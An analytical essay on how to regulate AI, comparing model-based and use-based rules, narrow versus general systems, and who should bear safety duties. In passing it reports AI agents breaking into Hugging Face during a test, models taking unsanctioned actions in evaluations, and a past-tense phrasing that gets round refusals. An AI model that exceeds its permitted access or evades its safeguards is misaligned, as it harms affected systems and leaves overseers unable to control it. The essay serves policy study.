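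In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be.

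Narayanan and Kapoor also use nuclear weapons as their main example. Governments have been able to limit the spread of these weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, and even so it has taken decades of inspections, diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Its core techniques are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and even paid access to capable models, then tighten the rules as the technology improved. If this would delay the spread by only a few months, they think governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse.

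This is a strong argument against trying to keep an ability out of circulation for good, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to contain their own agents during tests. OpenAI was responsible for containing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so such a rule would restrict the right party. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that one early measure, testing models before release, could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

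### The case for regulating models as well

Nvidia and IBM have suggested leaving AI to existing regulators, so that aviation authorities would oversee AI in aircraft and medical authorities would oversee AI in medicine. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, replies that this made sense when almost all AI was narrow. It argues that general-purpose models are different because people can misuse them in many fields, they are improving at unprecedented speed, and they may evade control. The group wants a central regulator that sets stricter requirements for more capable models.

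The argument about misuse is partly about who can fix a problem. Suppose a model refuses to help with dangerous biology unless the user phrases the request in the past tense. Regulators of hospitals, banks and schools could each order the organizations they supervise to add a filter, but only the developer can retrain the model. A criminal who subscribes to the model directly may not belong to any regulated sector.

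The better argument for regulating models is timing, and the incidents of summer 2026 strengthened it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when the model that most of them ran on had no customers, no deployer and no intended purpose, so rules on hiring, medicine or driving could not have applied. Supporters of use-based rules might propose treating dangerous AI tests as a regulated activity, as governments do with laboratories that handle pathogens. That would be sensible, but it would regulate developers before release, which is most of what supporters of model-based rules want.

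The three conditions are a fair test of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The first is met for accidents before release. The second is only partly met, because a severe cyber-attack is plausible but training compute does not show which models will cause one. In AISI's tests, only two of the seven models took unsanctioned actions, and the threshold would not have separated those two from the rest if all seven were above it. The third is probably met, because the duties are to test, secure and report on the model, and a company that can afford so much computation can also afford these duties. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

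### The case for narrow systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most detailed argument that the world could do without all-purpose AI agents. Researchers had often imagined advanced AI as a single general-purpose agent that would pursue goals in the world and rewrite itself to become more capable. Drexler starts instead from the services people want, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, none of which requires every ability. People will keep wanting new services, but AI can take over the tasks involved in developing new systems one by one. Any technology good enough to produce a self-improving agent could first be used to automate those tasks. He concludes that the agent would add a lot of risk and little value.

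Eric Drexler calls the alternative comprehensive AI services. Its safety advantages are familiar from other engineering. Developers can test each component separately, limit the information it receives and keeps, and have an independent system criticise its output.

Drexler thinks a component can have broad knowledge and still perform a safe, bounded task. A translation system, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well. His proposal therefore resembles the alert sorter, a general model restricted to one job, as much as it resembles the intrusion detector.

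The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Yoshua Bengio is also concerned with danger when he argues that a specialised model is "much more innocuous". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts more weight on dependability. He doubts that increasing the size of language models will alone make them reliable, and he favours tools designed for a known job.

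*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill in the US Congress, defines superintelligence partly by breadth. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

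Neither part of the definition would cover the drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents when its developers reversed its aim, because the software works only with molecules and cannot plan. A ban on breadth is meant to prevent people from losing control of AI, so other rules would have to deal with narrow systems that could help someone cause mass harm.

### Whether specialised systems can do the work

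If specialised systems did most jobs equally well, society would lose little by giving up general ones. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, sorted a public collection of more than 20,000 AI tasks into fields and found that language was only one of many. They report that most systems for automated driving and medical imaging use specialised models. Even the companies behind the best-known general models build specialised ones. Google DeepMind, for example, built AlphaFold to predict protein structures and GraphCast to forecast the weather.

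Kerry and Mishra also describe a trend in the other direction, citing business surveys in which generative tools are quickly taking over work that specialised systems used to do, including fraud detection and medical imaging. The gap between the share of companies using any AI and the share using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. This shows that generative AI has spread, but not that it has replaced specialised systems, because a bank that keeps its old fraud detector and adds a chatbot counts as a user of both. Both findings can be true if, as Kerry and Mishra suggest, a general model often takes the user's request while a specialised one does the analysis.

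Companies' choices are only indirect evidence of which kind of system works best. A hospital could test this directly by running both kinds on the records of the same past patients, giving each system only the information available before treatment, and comparing the errors that matter. It would also have to compare costs, which depend heavily on volume.

Suppose a purpose-built classifier costs $300,000 to develop and test, then a tenth of a cent per case. A general-purpose model costs $20,000 to set up for the same job, then five cents per case (invented figures). The classifier becomes cheaper after:

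(300,000 − 20,000) / (0.05 − 0.001) ≈ 5.7 million cases

A hospital that sorts 40,000 X-ray referrals a year would take about 143 years to reach that number, while a network with a million events a day would take less than a week.

Speed matters in network security as well. At three to five seconds per alert, a company would need 35 to 58 copies of a language model running day and night to judge a million events a day. One copy would need less than an hour and a half to judge the thousand or so alarms that a good detector raises. The sensible design is to have a narrow detector scan every event and a general model examine the ones it flags.

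The same reasoning suggests that a ban on general models would do the most harm to the many small jobs for which nobody would pay to build a special system, such as explaining a letter from the tax office in a language that few people speak. High-volume jobs with plenty of labelled data, such as fraud detection, could continue much as before. Supporters of narrow AI are probably right that specialised systems can do much of the most valuable work, but that doesn't make general models easy to replace.

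### Whether competition favours generality and autonomy

Even if narrow systems are good enough, companies may not stick to them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools, which only give people information, will lose out to agents, which act on it.

His economic argument is that people slow the process down, so removing them becomes more tempting as the AI improves. If a person's approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the process twice as fast. Suppose the alert sorter takes five seconds to judge an alert and an analyst takes five minutes to check it. Making the model instantaneous would save less than 2 per cent of the total time, while removing the analyst would save 98 per cent.

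People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose between the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, they were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Their main contribution now is preparing openings.

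Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which software to use. It can also refrain from acting when acting doesn't help, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain. Some evidence already supports the argument, since language models do better at arithmetic when they can run a calculator.

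These arguments concern autonomy rather than generality. A trading program can act a thousand times a second even though it can only trade. Companies want general models because they can spread the cost of one model over many products and give it another job with just a new paragraph of instructions. A government could therefore restrict autonomy without banning general models. A ban on general models, however, could still leave narrow systems that act too fast for anyone to stop.

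Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to hand decisions to AI systems where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different because their quality matters more than saving a few seconds. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them. Senior decision-makers would gain little by giving up that choice and would take a growing risk. He adds that a component optimised for a bounded task wastes no resources on anything else, so competition should make it more focused.

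Drexler's answer is convincing for a president or a chief executive, but most decisions are neither split-second nor strategic. Closing an alert, refunding a customer or changing a line of code could wait for a person, but companies save money by not waiting. Drexler also imagines a hurried leader choosing from a list of options by instinct. That would keep a person formally in charge, but such a choice may add little, since even experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment mostly followed wrong suggestions.

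Companies' behavior since then supports Branwen. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because users want it and it makes business sense. Training had made the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack unusually persistent. Still, Branwen accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters can slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Competition puts a company that holds back alone at a disadvantage, which is a reason for a common rule rather than proof that one would fail.

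### Narrow services that combine into a general one

A rule that favours narrow systems also has to account for combinations of them. Drexler says his comprehensive services would be as general as an all-purpose agent, and would include a service that coordinates all the others behind one interface. The result might look like a single general system to a customer.

Whether a combination of narrow systems is dangerous depends a great deal on what coordinates them. Suppose a company has 20 narrow services, including one that finds software flaws, one that writes emails and one that moves money. If a fixed program always calls three of them in the same order, an assessor can test that sequence. If the coordinator can call any service at each of five steps, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. If the coordinator is also a general-purpose model that writes its own plans, the company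 has built a general agent out of narrow services, and testing each service separately will not show what the agent can do.

Drexler recognises this and warns that linked services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The services he proposes could also be used to build the agents he wants to avoid, and he expects someone to do so unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then advanced services for security and advice would make such agents easier to control.

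That hope depends on systems checking one another independently, so it is weaker if the systems all run on the same few models. METR had this problem when it reviewed the July attack using a model that also ran some of the attacking agents. Drexler himself considers diversity among systems essential. In 2019 he could point to developers who were building separate components for vision, speech and planning. Since then, many companies have adapted one general model to each job, which makes the services cheaper but also more alike.

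A law that targets generality would have to cover the assembled system as well as each model in it. The European Commission's draft guidelines already take this approach to high-risk uses. To judge how general a system is, regulators would also need to ask who or what chooses its next step, and how many different actions are available at that step.

### Whether a law can draw the line

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any such boundary would hold, arguing on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that no natural line divides AI from other software. Today's most advanced systems have a recognisable structure, but developers could use many others, and a definition such as "powerful ways to help humans do stuff" would cover most software. Regulatory agencies also tend to expand over time, so he thinks an AI agency could end up supervising most computing.

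Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, answers that cost $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. They would cost about $37,000 at the threefold rate and about $37 at the thirtyfold rate. As costs fall, a regulator that wanted to control a given level of ability would soon have to watch far more companies and countries, and might need something like a world government to do it.

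His figures describe the cost of using a model, but the EU and California set their thresholds by training compute. Training a new leading model may remain expensive even when using an old one is cheap. A government that only wants to supervise the most powerful models could therefore keep its list short for some time. Hanson replies that if the rules held those models back, more and more companies would catch up and be covered too. That would be a problem for a long pause, but much less of one for a duty to test and report, which need not slow developers much.

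No sharp boundary separates AI from other software, but laws often draw lines through things that vary by degree, such as a driver's speed or blood alcohol level. How precise a line has to be depends on the consequences of being on the wrong side of it. A developer that is unsure whether its model counts as general-purpose under EU law can write the required documents and lose some time and money. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a developer would risk prison if it were unsure whether its model matches human performance across a "broad range" of tasks.

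Their summary doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Existing models may already qualify if the standard is an average person on a few dozen written tasks, but if it is the best experts at nearly everything, the ban might apply only after the danger it is meant to prevent has arrived. The words "can easily be modified" are also unclear, because new software around a model can greatly raise its scores. The methods for measuring generality could help, but they don't set a threshold either, so legislators or the new agency would have to choose one.

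Hanson also objects that regulation works best when it responds to concrete cases of harm, and that people mostly learn to control a technology by working with examples of it. The first point now partly supports regulation, because the incidents of 2026 are concrete cases. On the second, any ban would limit this kind of learning, though developers can learn a good deal from models below the banned level.

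### Who should carry the burden

Lawmakers can place the duty to make an AI product safe on the developer of the general-purpose model, on the specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, or on both. Regulating uses seems to favour placing it on the specialist, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show how that could make a product less safe.

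In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer moves first and brings the technology up to safety level g. The specialist then raises it to a final level S. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals S. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: S/2 − g²

Specialist: S/2 − (S − g)²

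With no regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, the figure that Laufer and colleagues use. The product was already safer than that. But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even without its help, so it can do no safety work and leave it all to the specialist. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer earns more than before, and the product is slightly less safe.

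The table shows this case and three others, all with revenue shared equally.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

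With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Safety falls most, by a quarter, just above 0.375. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with almost all the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, unless one takes all of it.

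The last row shows the more hopeful result. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. A promise alone would not have achieved this, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, leaving the developer worse off than with no deal. A law that binds both companies prevents the specialist from stopping short. The gain to both may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

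These results depend on the assumptions:

- Customers can see how safe a product is and pay more for safety. If they didn't, an unregulated developer would have no reason to add any in this version of the game, and so nothing to withdraw.
- The regulator can measure safety and punishes every violation severely. For a general-purpose model, nobody can yet measure safety as one number.
- One company's safety work can replace the other's. In practice only the developer can filter the original training data, and only the deployer can limit what the product may do on its own network.
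- The specialist never makes the model less safe. In reality, ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

Laufer and colleagues relax some of these limits. In one simulation with three specialists, where the companies also invest in performance, a rule on the specialists alone lowered safety for two of the three. But a real developer may sell to thousands of customers under different rules and has a reputation to protect. The model is good evidence that an incentive exists, but not of its size.

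In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds an app for clinical notes. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which single company can best prevent harm, because a product may need contributions from several companies, and a rule for one changes what the others do. The EU's rules already allow something similar, since a vendor that forbids high-risk uses does not have to help a hospital that puts its product to such a use anyway.

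Courts might not correct this. Wang and colleagues point out that courts generally don't hold the maker of a general-purpose product responsible for harm it couldn't foresee. Telephone companies, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Further training also changes a model, which makes it hard to trace a fault to one company. Even so, Wang and colleagues would not excuse the developers, because only a few companies develop these models, and they control the core of the technology and have great power over their customers.

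It is probably best to give each company the duties that only it can carry out. The developer would be responsible for training data, security, containment during tests and honest information about the model. The deployer would be responsible for permissions, tests on local cases and review by staff. This favours rules on both models and uses, though the two sets need not be equally strict.

### What evidence should change minds

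The case for use-based rules weakens if serious incidents keep happening before release, or if one flaw causes harm in several industries and no sector's regulator can get the developer to fix it. Model rules are harder to defend if their thresholds don't predict harm. Once there are enough incident reports, researchers could check this by comparing models just above and just below a threshold, adjusting for how widely people use each one. If the two groups cause serious incidents at about the same rate, the threshold is doing little good.

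The argument over resilience depends on how long a freely downloadable model takes to match a leading model's dangerous new ability, and how long defenders need to prepare, for example by repairing the software that such models can attack. Researchers could measure both. If the downloadable model catches up in six months and defenders need four, holding back a release could prevent a lot of damage. If defenders need two years, a short delay won't be enough, and governments would have to speed up the defences or restrict models for much longer.

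Advocates of narrow systems need trials in which specialised services, managed by a coordinator, do a whole job that companies now give to a general agent. The trials should measure cost and errors, and include some tasks that can't be completed by permitted means. The case for restricting general agents becomes much stronger if the narrow version does nearly as well and stays within its limits, and weaker if it costs several times as much or its coordinator also starts looking for forbidden methods.

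The EU may soon provide a rough test of the backfiring effect. Its duties for many high-risk uses start in December 2027, and researchers could check whether model developers then do less safety work for the customers affected. The test would be rough because the developers already have duties too. Laufer and colleagues recommend regulating both, so a good result would fit their theory but could not show what would have happened if the EU had regulated only uses.
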